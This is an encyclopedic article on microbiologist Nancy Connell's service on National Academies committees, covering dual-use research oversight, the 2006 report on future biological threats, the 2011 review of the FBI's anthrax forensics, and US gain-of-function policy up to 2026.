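# Nancy Connell's work on National Academies committees on dual-use life sciences research

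## Connell's roles at the National Academies and what each role says about authorship

Nancy Connell is a microbial geneticist and professor emerita at Rutgers New Jersey Medical School. Since 2004 she has served on committees of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that study how people might misuse biology and what to do about it. The National Academies are private bodies that advise the government on science under an 1863 congressional charter. Many of their older reports carry the name of the National Research Council, their operating arm. Connell's committees have studied the future of biological weapons, the FBI's scientific work on the 2001 anthrax letters, the teaching of responsible science and, most recently, biological threats that artificial intelligence might make possible.

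Federal agencies pay for many of these reports, and people on all sides of the biosecurity debate cite them, so it matters who is responsible for the text. Connell's name appears in the front pages of reports she helped write, one report whose outside review she supervised, and at least one publication that lists her only as a board member. Her name in these documents is not enough evidence to quote their recommendations as her opinion.

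Connell came to the subject through both activism and laboratory work. In 1984 she chaired a committee on the military use of biological research at the Council for Responsible Genetics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to her entry in the National Academies' *Trends in Science and Technology Relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention*. She earned a doctorate at Harvard and worked at the New Jersey medical school from 1992 to 2018, mainly on drugs against the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and anthrax. The Department of Defense was among her funders. From 1997 she ran the school's biosafety level three laboratory, a high-containment facility for dangerous germs, and chaired the university's Institutional Biosafety Committee, the local panel that reviews hazardous experiments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Members of Scientists Working Group*.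 She now also chairs the Rutgers committee on dual-use research. When she joined her first National Academies committee in 2004, she had spent seven years on the kind of local panel whose role the National Academies were proposing to expand.

### Dual-use research and the 2004 report

Stewart (2021), in *Haynes Joins NIH Biosecurity Advisory Board*, explains that the government uses the term "dual-use research" for work that has a legitimate scientific purpose but could also yield information or tools that do harm if misused. Suppose a team works out how a bacterium evades a vaccine. Vaccine makers need that knowledge to design a better product, but a hostile group could use it to choose or make a strain that the existing vaccine does not stop.

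In 2004 the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report that set the terms of the later American debate over dual-use research. According to the Online Ethics Center's summary of the same title, the report's central proposal was that seven types of experiment should need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA research at some 400 US institutions. These were experiments that would make an infectious agent more lethal, make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to drugs, make an agent easier to transmit, widen its range of hosts, help it evade detection, or enable weaponization.

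The committee behind the 2004 report wanted scientists to govern themselves where possible. It advised the government not to regulate scientific publishing and to rely on researchers and journals to screen papers for security risks, partly because biological knowledge and tools had spread so widely that rules binding only American researchers would achieve little. Self-governance in the United States had the same limit, since a biosafety committee in New Jersey has no authority over a laboratory abroad, so the report also proposed an international forum to encourage similar measures elsewhere. Connell's biographies do not list her as a member of this committee.

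The following year the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel that advises on the oversight of dual-use research. HHS (2005), the US health department, named the first 24 members on June 29, 2005, a day before the board's first meeting. The NSABB defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as the narrower class of life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, and it too settled on seven kinds of experiment. US policy requires special review of DURC. The rules are still changing. In September 2026 the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter, covered reactions to new federal guidance on high-risk life sciences research.

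The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the US law implementing the treaty is based on intent. The law makes it a crime to weaponize biology, or to possess highly hazardous biological material without a peaceful, protective or research purpose. DURC review instead assesses the experiment, so it can apply to a scientist with blameless motives.

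Connell has served on the NSABB, which is not part of the National Academies. She was invited in October 2018 to serve a four-year term, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Senior Scholar Nancy Connell appointed to NIH National Science Advisory Board* (2018). The term would have run until about 2022. MIT Seminar XXI's *Nancy Connell Session Overview*, a biography from her later years on the National Academies' staff, describes her service in the past tense, but no exact end date is public. The 2018 announcement also quotes Connell, who wanted regulation to "maintain a delicate balance between oversight and initiative" and to protect legitimate scientific exploration. Her own statement is stronger evidence of her views than any committee's recommendation.

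### How the National Academies make a report

A study usually starts with a sponsor and a question. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Department of Defense, sponsored the National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020). The question, which the National Academies call the statement of task, was what the department's Biological Threat Reduction Program should aim for over the next five years. That program works with partner countries to prevent the misuse of biological materials and catch outbreaks early.

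The National Academies then choose a committee. Members serve without pay and must meet conflict-of-interest standards, according to a National Academies news release on an earlier biosecurity study. They gather evidence, deliberate, and agree on findings and recommendations. Outside experts then review the draft. The 2020 report had fourteen reviewers, whose comments remain confidential. The National Academies neither asked them to endorse the conclusions nor showed them the final version. Two other people oversaw the review and had to make sure that the committee considered every comment. The committee and the National Academies are jointly responsible for the resulting consensus study report. The sponsor does not have to agree with it.

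Committee members can reach consensus from different starting points. In the preface to the 2020 report, the co-chairs, Gerald Keusch from global health and David Franz from the military, wrote that their two communities stress different parts of the same problem and that this had made the study "challenging". They did not record who argued for what, and readers of National Academies reports seldom find out. A recommendation is therefore the committee's, and attributing it to one member requires separate evidence, such as an article or interview under that member's name.

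Workshop proceedings are even weaker evidence of a committee member's conclusions, because they record what people said at a meeting and neither the National Academies nor the planning committee endorses the contents. In *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts*, Sharples and Lowenthal (2019) reported on a two-day meeting held in Amsterdam in June 2018 at the State Department's request. Twenty-one people from 19 organizations discussed how funders should build and support laboratories in poorer countries. The overview includes the observations that no comprehensive list of such laboratories exists and that biosecurity has not had proper attention in low-resource countries. Connell was one of five people on the planning committee. However, Sharples and Lowenthal state that including an observation implies no consensus among the planners or the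 participants, and that they, as rapporteurs, and the National Academies are responsible for the text. Citing either observation as Connell's finding would therefore be a mistake.

### What each of Connell's roles implies

Of Connell's roles at the National Academies, membership of an authoring committee links her most closely to a text. She was one of eleven committee members responsible for the National Research Council's *Developing Capacities for Teaching Responsible Science in the MENA Region* (2013), a report on education in the Middle East and North Africa. A reader may infer that she took part in the work and shares responsibility for the whole report. The report does not show which passages she drafted or which proposals she pressed for.

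The Board on Life Sciences has overseen many of the National Academies' biosecurity studies. Publications list its members because the projects fall under the board, not because the members wrote them. Connell was on the 2013 report's authoring committee but is not among the 20 board members it lists. In the National Academies' *The Board on Life Sciences, the Board on Chemical Sciences and Technology*, an appendix from her Rutgers years, she appears only as a board member, and nothing in the list connects her to the writing. She joined the board some time between the 2013 report and her move to Johns Hopkins in 2018, and had left it by the time of the MIT biography.

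From 2021 to 2024 Connell was a paid senior scholar at the National Academies, attached to the Board on Life Sciences and the Division of Policy and Global Affairs. The dates come from the roster for the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, the study now in progress. Staff organize studies and sometimes do the writing, as with the 2019 proceedings, whose two rapporteurs were both on the project's staff. But a consensus report does not record the staff's agreement, so a staff credit for Connell would be evidence that she worked on a report and little evidence of whether she agreed with its recommendations.

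Connell and Gail Cassell of Harvard oversaw the outside review of the 2020 report. This is the easiest of Connell's roles to misread. She was not on the ten-person committee, and her job was closer to a journal editor's than to an author's. She had to make sure the committee dealt with criticism properly, whatever she thought of its strategy.

The table lists the publications and studies for which a roster, a front page or an official biography confirms Connell's role. The National Research Council's *Biographies of Committee Members and Staff* (2013) is the evidence for the two earliest committees. Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Nancy D. Connell*, a conference biography, adds the year 2004 for the first.

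| Year | Publication or study | Kind | Connell's role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Future biological threats | Consensus study report | Committee member | Biography, National Research Council |
| 2011 | The FBI's anthrax science | Consensus study report | Committee member | Biography, National Research Council |
| 2011 | Scientific trends and the BWC | Committee report after a 2010 workshop in Beijing | Committee member | Roster, National Academies |
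| 2013 | Teaching responsible science | Committee report | Committee member | Front matter, National Research Council |
| 2019 | Laboratories in low-resource settings | Workshop proceedings | Planning committee member | Front matter, Sharples and Lowenthal |
| 2020 | Biological threat reduction | Consensus study report | Oversaw the outside review | Front matter, National Academies |
| In progress, 2026 | AI-enabled biological threats | Study under way | Committee member | Roster, National Academies |

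Biographies put the total much higher. *Nancy Connell*, from the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, gives over 15 committees. The table confirms six, made up of five authoring committees and one planning committee. Adding the Board on Life Sciences and the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) makes eight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation already gave the figure of more than 15 when Connell was at Johns Hopkins, before the AI study began, so that figure can include at most seven of the eight, which leaves at least nine committees unidentified. The biographies do not explain how the committees were counted, and some of the unidentified ones may be planning groups that wrote nothing.

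### The Committee on International Security and Arms Control

The National Academy of Sciences formed CISAC in 1980 as a permanent committee to bring scientific expertise to problems of security and arms control. The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*, a 2017 web page, describes dialogues with Russia since 1981, China since 1988 and India since 1999. These are unofficial talks between scientists, which can continue when relations between their governments are bad. CISAC also runs workshops and sponsors studies, many of them on nuclear weapons and nuclear materials.

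The National Academies' July 2026 roster still has that nuclear emphasis. Persis Drell, a Stanford physicist and former director of the SLAC accelerator laboratory, chairs the committee. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, is vice chair, and Jennifer Heimberg is the director. Only three of the 28 members have worked mainly in infectious disease or public health: Connell, the former US drug regulator Margaret Hamburg, and the virologist James LeDuc, whose entry describes him as director of a maximum-containment laboratory in Texas. The others include specialists in nuclear weapons, cyber operations, space and China, along with the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

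CISAC has nonetheless worked on biology for decades. Jo Husbands directed CISAC and its Working Group on Biological Weapons Control from 1991 to 2005. Husbands later moved to the Board on Life Sciences and worked on the 2013 teaching project, whose committee included Connell. CISAC has also published a workshop summary on the worldwide spread of high-containment laboratories, and the 2020 report on biological threat reduction was a CISAC study.

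The roster does not give the year Connell joined. Her entry was written while she was at Johns Hopkins and mentions her NSABB appointment as recent, which suggests a date of late 2018 or soon after. She was certainly a member before she left Johns Hopkins in 2021.

CISAC's public pages do not attribute any report, passage or dialogue to Connell as a member. The 2019 proceedings, listed on the committee's publications page, credit her for serving on the workshop's planning committee, and the 2020 study credits her for overseeing the review. She may well have contributed to CISAC's meetings and talks with foreign scientists, but much of that work takes place in private, and the public record does not show what she said or did there.

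## The 2006 report on future biological threats and what became of its advice

In 2004, Connell joined a committee that had to consider what new biological weapons scientific advances might make possible. The 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism had dealt mainly with the oversight of American research and mostly left that question aside. The new committee's report was the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006). The Institute of Medicine was then the health branch of the National Academies.

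Stanley Lemon of the University of Texas Medical Branch and David Relman of Stanford co-chaired the committee. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report lists 19 members, including Connell and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Their backgrounds ranged from emerging infections to law enforcement and arms control. The Department of Homeland Security and the Intelligence Technology Innovation Center were among the six funders.

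### Why the committee published no list of threats

The committee had to look five to ten years ahead for research that could contribute to new biological agents, and judge how genetic engineering, alone or combined with other technologies, might make such agents more damaging. It also had to work out what would enable a person, an organization or a country to master these technologies, and recommend the knowledge and tools that security agencies, scientists and health officials would need in response.

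The committee acknowledged that many readers would want a ranked list of future threats, but it declined to write one because it expected any such list to stay useful for only months. RNA interference, a way of silencing individual genes, and synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and systems, had both already become prominent since the committee first met. In the preface to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report, the committee predicted that its work would "in some respects be out of date by 2007".

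The refusal made the report less useful to officials deciding which vaccines to stockpile, because they have to choose particular diseases and need more than a method for thinking about threats to do so. Still, no major terrorist attack with biological agents is publicly known to have happened by 2020, though the committee had repeated a National Intelligence Council forecast that one probably would.

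In place of a list, the committee sorted technologies by what people use them to do. Its work went before the NSABB in 2006 as a slide presentation, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity and the Future of the Life Sciences*, which includes examples of each group:

- **Acquiring diversity.** These technologies produce large numbers of new molecules or organisms, among which something useful may turn up. In combinatorial chemistry, for instance, a drug company makes thousands of related compounds and tests them all.
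- **Directed design.** Here the scientist knows in advance what to build. Reverse genetics, which starts from a chosen genetic sequence, can help to produce a vaccine strain.
- **Understanding and manipulating systems.** A biologist can use RNA interference to turn off one gene and learn what it normally does.
- **Production, delivery and packaging.** Microencapsulation, which encloses a substance in tiny capsules, can make a medicine release slowly in the body.

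An analyst can use the scheme to classify a technology that did not exist in 2006, because it does not depend on naming organisms. It also draws attention to combinations of technologies. A new molecule, for example, may have little practical use, beneficial or harmful, until someone finds a way to deliver it. However, the scheme does not rank developments, so two analysts using it could still disagree about which one deserved attention first.

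### The five recommendations

The committee's first recommendation was to keep the exchange of information in the life sciences as free as possible. It reaffirmed National Security Decision Directive 189, a 1985 order by President Reagan under which the results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them. The committee said any new security rule should rest on sound science and be likely to reduce risk without unduly hindering research. It also wanted the United States to keep training foreign scientists. American biology had long depended on talent from abroad, and the country could no longer assume it led in every important technology.

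The report's second recommendation was to take a wider view of threats. US biodefense concentrated on agents on priority lists, including select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession and use the government regulates. Officials had chosen many of the listed agents partly because some countries had developed them as weapons in the twentieth century. The committee asked the government to consider the properties that make an agent dangerous and how technology might change them. It was also concerned about threats that are not germs, such as the misuse of bioregulators, small compounds that affect the immune, nervous and hormonal systems. It accepted that some listed agents might be the most accessible to attackers without much technical skill, but expected that to change as advanced research spread around the world.

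The third recommendation was for Congress to create an independent science and technology advisory group for the intelligence community. The committee thought that too few intelligence analysts had training in the life sciences, that those with training lost touch with the field, and that agencies moved them between posts before they could develop deep expertise. Their knowledge seldom influenced what intelligence the agencies collected. The committee thought the newly formed NSABB could not fill the gap because its charter did not cover anticipating threats.

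The committee then asked life scientists around the world to develop a shared culture of awareness and responsibility. It valued the BWC and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention for setting norms but did not think treaties were enough. It favored codes of conduct but warned that they work only when education and the example of senior scientists reinforce them. It also proposed a loose global network of scientists who would watch for misuse. A member might quietly counsel a careless colleague, or report someone to the authorities if the work looked malicious. The committee conceded that the network might achieve little beyond public disapproval, and it would mainly reach legitimate scientists.

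The last recommendation was to strengthen public health, on the assumption that prevention would sometimes fail. The committee called for better coordination between local, state and federal agencies, earlier diagnosis, and incentives for companies to develop broadly effective drugs and vaccines, because the market for them was too uncertain. It was more cautious about environmental sensors, which it wanted deployed only where solid evidence showed that they worked. Unlike with the other four recommendations, the money is well spent even if nobody ever attacks, because a health system that can detect and contain an engineered disease can do the same for a natural one.

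The committee called its measures a "web of protection" and compared them to fire prevention. A town relies on building codes, smoke detectors, sprinklers, hydrants, fire trucks and insurance rather than stationing a truck on every block, and if one measure fails, others can compensate. The comparison is a sensible guide to policy, but it makes the advice hard to test. The committee claimed only that its measures would probably reduce risk "in aggregate", so neither the absence of an attack nor the failure of one measure could show whether the advice was right.

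### The argument over open publication

The committee defended openness as good for science. It also argued that restricting information would probably not reduce the risk of misuse and could leave the country less secure. The conclusions of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report contain five arguments for this.

The committee gave most weight to the argument that secrecy would hinder defense. Countermeasures often come from unexpected combinations of ideas that nobody can plan, as when scientists applied findings about gene silencing in plants to the search for human medicines, and secrecy makes such combinations less likely. The committee also argued that no international body could police all the work with some potential for misuse. Such work goes on in medicine, agriculture, energy and even electronics, and often nobody recognizes the potential until years later.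 Screening staff, guarding buildings and keeping inventories would also cost far more if controls extended beyond the listed agents.

The committee's fourth argument was that suppression tends to fail, and it had a recent example. The US health department had asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to suppress or alter a paper on the risk of botulinum toxin in the milk supply. The request brought the paper far more attention, and some of its content had already appeared in the *New York Times* six weeks before. The fifth argument concerned the culture of biology, in which researchers have little experience of secret work. The committee feared that restrictions would drive good researchers out of the fields where the country most needed them.

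There are good replies to some of this. The committee itself noted that many people credit secrecy with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Biology is much harder to contain, but an incomplete control can still be worth having. If a hostile group has to solve a difficult step for itself, it may give up or make a mistake. The argument that the knowledge is already public is strong for general biology but weak for detailed instructions. The committee accepted that suppressing a "recipe" for making and delivering a weapon might be justified, but it found a recipe hard to define and admitted that it had "labored without much success" to describe the exceptions.

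The five arguments also concern deliberate misuse far more than accidents. The harm from an altered virus escaping a laboratory doesn't depend on whether the team published its results. Someone could therefore accept the committee's whole case for open publication and still think that certain experiments should not take place. Much of the dispute over US policy has since moved to whether such experiments should be done.

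### From lists of agents to a funding ban

The 2006 presentation to the NSABB listed four points as relevant to the board's work: open exchange, the breadth of the threat, its international character and the responsibility of scientists. One slide included the recommendation that the government "get beyond lists". The presentation is evidence that the advice reached federal advisers, but not that they acted on it. The follow-up in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* came from the report's own authors, so it is not independent evidence of how the report was received.

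Six years later, the government did the opposite of what the slide advised. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 on DURC relied on a list of agents, so an experiment with an unlisted organism could escape review however worrying its likely result. A list does let scientists see at once whether the rules apply, and universities can count the laboratories affected. The National Academies' 2017 report on DURC found that policy was fragmented and that most life scientists had little awareness of the issue. Connell is not confirmed as a member of the committee for that report. Its findings fell well short of the shared culture of responsibility that the 2006 committee had hoped for.

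In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy to replace the 2012 and 2014 policies and separate guidance on potential pandemic pathogens. COGR, an association of research institutions, warned its members that the new policy would cover work previously exempt because it involved only small amounts of toxin. The policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, President Trump signed an executive order on May 5 that paused "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, and gave officials 120 days to write new rules. In June the National Institutes of Health announced that it would end its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight.

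The new rules came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaces the 2024 policy and prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers experiments that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection or recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project only might meet both conditions, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

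The policy has no list of pathogens and describes this as a shift to a "risk-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, also contrasts it with earlier frameworks built around a limited number of regulated pathogens. Moving away from a list is close to what the 2006 committee recommended, but the committee wanted a broader view so that analysts and health officials would be prepared, and it did not propose banning everything that view covered.

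Without a list, researchers must judge before applying for money whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" and how serious its effects could be. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report prohibited work can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article on the policy, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the rules could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who reviewed the draft of the 2006 report, sees the policy as an attempt to discourage infectious disease research in general. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease that was a main subject of Connell's laboratory research.

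The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. The policy's defenders can answer that better facilities reduce accidents without eliminating them, and that a few experiments could do more harm than any likely benefit would justify. That argument is much stronger for pathogens that could cause a pandemic than for tuberculosis.

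The rules were still incomplete in late 2026. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until November 17, to issue detailed guidance. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. In mid-November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's online tracker of regulatory changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep checking for guidance.

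A separate federal policy regulates materials. According to Harvard Medical School, by July 13, 2027, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules. This policy avoids most of the 2006 committee's objections to secrecy, because it doesn't restrict publication and it applies when an order can still be stopped. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money, and that covering them would take an act of Congress.

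### Which recommendations became policy

The wider view of threats has come closest to adoption, but it took twenty years and was adopted only partly, because the separate select agent regulations still work from a list. There is no evidence that the report caused the change. The 2026 policy is based on the executive order and a 2023 law, and it does not mention the report. The policy's seven outcomes also resemble the seven types of experiment in the 2004 report, so that report is at least as likely a source.

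The record on openness is mixed. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal preparedness office, states that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Yet the U.S. Government can now make limits on sharing information a condition of a grant, and it encourages journals to consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. The 1985 directive that the committee endorsed made classification the means of control and ruled out other restrictions on reporting unless a statute provided for them. Conditions on unclassified research are hard to reconcile with that principle. The ban on funding research in countries of concern also conflicts with the committee's advice on international exchange, although the policy permits other collaboration abroad.

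The shared culture of responsibility has partly become a legal duty. Institutions must now train their researchers every year, and scientists must attest in writing that they have assessed their proposals. This may raise awareness, which was low in 2017, but the committee had hoped scientists would notice problems without being prompted.

Even if the government had fully carried out the other two recommendations, the report's influence would be difficult to prove. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had proposed a similar advisory group in March 2005, a year before the report came out, and the committee cited that proposal in support of its own. The National Research Council had made many of the same public health recommendations in 2002, and governments have since had other reasons to spend on public health, from avian flu to COVID-19. In the preface,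 the committee called its conclusion about public health the most important, but also the least novel and so the least likely to be heeded.

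## Two reports of 2011: the FBI's anthrax science and the Biological Weapons Convention

In 2009 the National Research Council appointed a 16-member committee, including Connell, to look back at the anthrax attacks of fall 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five of them died.

The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had died by suicide that July, as prosecutors prepared charges, so the case never went to trial. According to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), several experts doubted the findings and called for an independent review, and in September 2008 the FBI said it would ask the National Academies for one.

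### What the committee could judge

Alice Gast, the president of Lehigh University, chaired the committee. David Relman, who had co-chaired the 2006 study, was vice chair, and the members included microbiologists, chemists, statisticians and a federal judge. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes their charge, which was to decide whether the FBI's techniques were reliable and properly validated, and whether the bureau had drawn the right scientific conclusions from them. They could not give a view on anyone's guilt, weigh the science against the rest of the case, or review fingerprints, handwriting or behavioral analysis.

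The committee depended on what the FBI gave it, which at first was about 9,000 pages of documents. It never received the bureau's scientific conclusions in writing, as Gast and Relman complained in the National Research Council preface, so it had to work from oral briefings and the summary that the Justice Department published when it closed the case in February 2010. Late that year, when the finished draft was already at the FBI for a security check, the bureau offered more material. The committee met again in January 2011 and revised the report, but it never saw the classified files.

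### How the FBI compared the spores

The spores in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The Army institute received the strain and later shared it with laboratories around the world. Identifying the strain narrowed the search to places that had Ames stocks, but those stocks were so closely related that ordinary strain tests could not distinguish them.

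The FBI's scientists grew spores from the letters and noticed that a few colonies looked different from the rest. They traced the differences to mutations, and contractors developed tests for four of these mutations. Any laboratory stock that contained all four was a possible source.

To search for a match, the FBI built a repository of 1,070 Ames samples from 20 laboratories. Contractors could screen 1,059 of them, and 947 gave a clear result for all four mutations. Eight samples had all four, seven from the Army institute and one from another laboratory. Relman told reporters that all eight reportedly traced back to a single flask, RMR-1029, which was in Ivins's custody. Its contents came from 35 production runs, pooled in 1997 to supply spores for vaccine and drug studies. The National Research Council committee thought this history probably explained why the flask contained several mutants.

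### Why a match was not proof

The FBI's statistical consultant divided eight by 947 and gave the result, 0.84 percent, as the probability that a sample would have all four mutations, which made a coincidental match look very unlikely. The calculation assumes that the samples were independent draws from a larger population, but laboratories had been sharing the Ames strain for twenty years, and many of the samples were in effect copies of one another. The committee concluded that the percentage was meaningless and that it could not estimate the probability of a coincidental match from this collection.

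Seven of the eight matches came from the Army institute, but so had 598 of the 947 samples. If the eight matches had been scattered at random among the samples, the institute would have had seven or eight of them about one time in seven, so its share is less damning than it may seem. This calculation doesn't affect the FBI's better evidence, which was that every match it found led back to the same flask.

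The FBI might not have found every match. Scientists later took 30 samples from RMR-1029 itself, and only 16 tested positive for all four mutations. Eight showed three, five showed two, and one showed a single mutation. So a stock elsewhere with all four could have been among the 939 samples that did not match. The instructions to laboratories were also vague. A scientist could follow them by picking as few as two colonies, which might easily miss a rare mutant. In most cases the FBI relied on scientists to send in their own samples, although one of them might be the culprit. It also could not be sure that it had reached every laboratory with the strain.

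Two stocks might also have acquired the same mutations separately, because growing anthrax in bulk can favor the same kinds of mutant each time. There is some evidence against this. One researcher who had studied such mutants submitted 296 samples, of which three had one particular mutation of the four and none had the other three. The committee criticized the FBI for not exploring the possibility rigorously. The spores in the letters also could not have come straight from the flask, so if they did descend from RMR-1029, someone had grown a new batch from it at least once.

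The committee therefore called the genetic results "consistent with" the flask as the source. In its National Research Council report, it defined this phrase to mean that the data can neither confirm nor rule out a link. The phrase is the weakest of four grades, below "suggest", "indicate" and "demonstrate". The committee did not apply this scale strictly, since it also wrote in its chapter on the repository that the matches "clearly" suggest a relationship. The flask was the FBI's best scientific lead, and the report did not clear it.

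The Justice Department had also argued that Ivins tried to mislead investigators. A sample he submitted in April 2002, supposedly from the flask, had none of the four mutations. The department wrote in its summary that a genuine sample could not have tested negative for all four, because none of the 30 repeat samples had shown fewer than three. The committee counted six that had, and the department corrected its summary in October 2010. The committee estimated a chance of around 1 percent that both copies of a genuine sample would test negative. That is still strong evidence that the sample was not genuine, but the estimate treats the two copies as independent. Ivins submitted them together, so a single fault in preparation could have affected both.

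### Silicon and the skill of the attacker

The powders contained a lot of silicon, which had led to years of speculation that someone had added a substance to make the spores spread more easily through the air. Such an additive would have pointed to a more sophisticated attacker. The committee agreed with the FBI that there was no evidence of an additive. The silicon was inside the spores' coats, rather than on the outer surface where an additive would have been. However, test batches made for comparison did not reproduce the high silicon content, and the *New York Post* powder contained much more silicon than measurements of its individual spores could account for. The committee received no compelling explanation.

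The committee was less willing to accept the Justice Department's statement that the mailer "must have possessed significant technical skill". It found no scientific basis for estimating the skill required, and thought the preparation could have taken from a few days to several months. This mattered to the case because the department's claim had reduced the number of possible suspects (Associated Press, 2011).

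### Two recommendations, neither on dual-use research

The committee's review covered forensics and biodefense, and neither of its two recommendations concerns the oversight of dual-use research. The committee asked for a review of the classified material, including tests on samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Those tests had given inconsistent signs of DNA from the Ames strain. The committee also asked officials to explain clearly to the public and policymakers what forensic science can and cannot establish after a biological attack.

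The facts of the case do bear on oversight. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a biodefense researcher using material made for vaccine work. The committee also described how weak the rules on select agents were in 2001. They mainly covered transfers between laboratories, so the government had no systematic record of who possessed anthrax. But the committee offered these points as background to the FBI's difficulties and proposed no changes to the rules. The report contains no advice on dual-use policy, either from Connell or from the committee as a whole.

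### How the FBI, the press and Congress's auditors responded

The FBI and the Justice Department replied on the day of publication. They thanked the committee and said that science had provided leads, but that "the totality of the investigative process" had decided the case. This fairly describes the limits of the committee, whose review did not cover the interviews, searches and emails. But the agencies did not answer the criticism, because they did not defend the word "conclusively" in the department's own summary, which had stated that RMR-1029 "was conclusively identified as the parent material".

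Press reports mostly got this distinction right. The Associated Press reported that investigators had overstated the science but that the panel did not contradict their conclusion about Ivins. KPBS's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case*, a story from NPR, added that the case was largely circumstantial. Weaker genetic evidence matters more in such a case, because nobody reported seeing Ivins prepare the spores or mail the letters.

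Three members of the House of Representatives then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, for a further technical review. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the four contractors' genetic tests were generally sound, although one contractor had skipped a key step in checking its test. GAO criticized the FBI's statistical approach much as the committee had, because the bureau had not fully understood how the mutations arise, rigorously controlled sampling or measured uncertainty. Like the committee, GAO took no position on who sent the letters.

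The FBI accepted GAO's two recommendations, and GAO now lists both as implemented. A national bioforensics center validates the tests, and the FBI has created a post for a senior statistician. The committee deserves some credit, because the GAO auditors designed their study to build on the committee's findings. GAO's review did not cover the overseas samples, so it did not settle the committee's request about the classified material.

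### The Beijing workshop

While the FBI was checking the draft of the anthrax review, Connell was in Beijing for an international workshop on scientific trends relevant to the BWC, hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences from October 31 to November 3, 2010. Connell was one of two Americans on the ten-member planning committee. The National Research Council agenda lists two talks by Connell, one on vaccines and other medical countermeasures and one summarizing the science the FBI had used in the anthrax case. The anthrax review committee's findings on that science were not public until February 2011.

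Almost 80 people from 28 countries took part, including researchers from China's military medical academy and officials from the US State Department, which was among the sponsors. One evening the NSABB and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a video session on responsibility in dual-use research. Roderick Flower, a British pharmacologist, chaired the planning committee. He had also chaired a similar workshop in 2006, before the treaty's previous review conference.

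Unlike ordinary workshop proceedings, the committee's report, *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (National Research Council, 2011), contains findings that the whole committee agreed on. But the committee's instructions barred it from recommending policy, because that choice belonged to the treaty's 164 members. In the preface, Flower credits three staff members with much of the early drafting, so some of the wording may not be the committee members' own.

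The committee identified no discovery since 2006 that had fundamentally changed the life sciences. Progress had been fastest in tools, especially computing and automated laboratory equipment, and the complexity of living things was still a serious obstacle to designing them. These findings are compatible with the 2006 committee's warning that lists of threats go out of date quickly, because new tools can change who is able to do something even when the underlying science has not changed much.

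The second trend was the spread of that ability. More developing countries had strong research sectors, and commercial kits allowed people with less training to do work that had once required experts. The committee noted that this could make misuse easier, but that complex projects still depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work. It saw little hope of reversing the spread and many reasons to welcome it, since more countries could now detect outbreaks and help investigate them.

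Biology was also merging with chemistry, engineering, mathematics and computer science. A product of both biology and chemistry might fall under the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention or both. The committee wanted governments to understand this overlap better before deciding whether to change how they applied the treaties.

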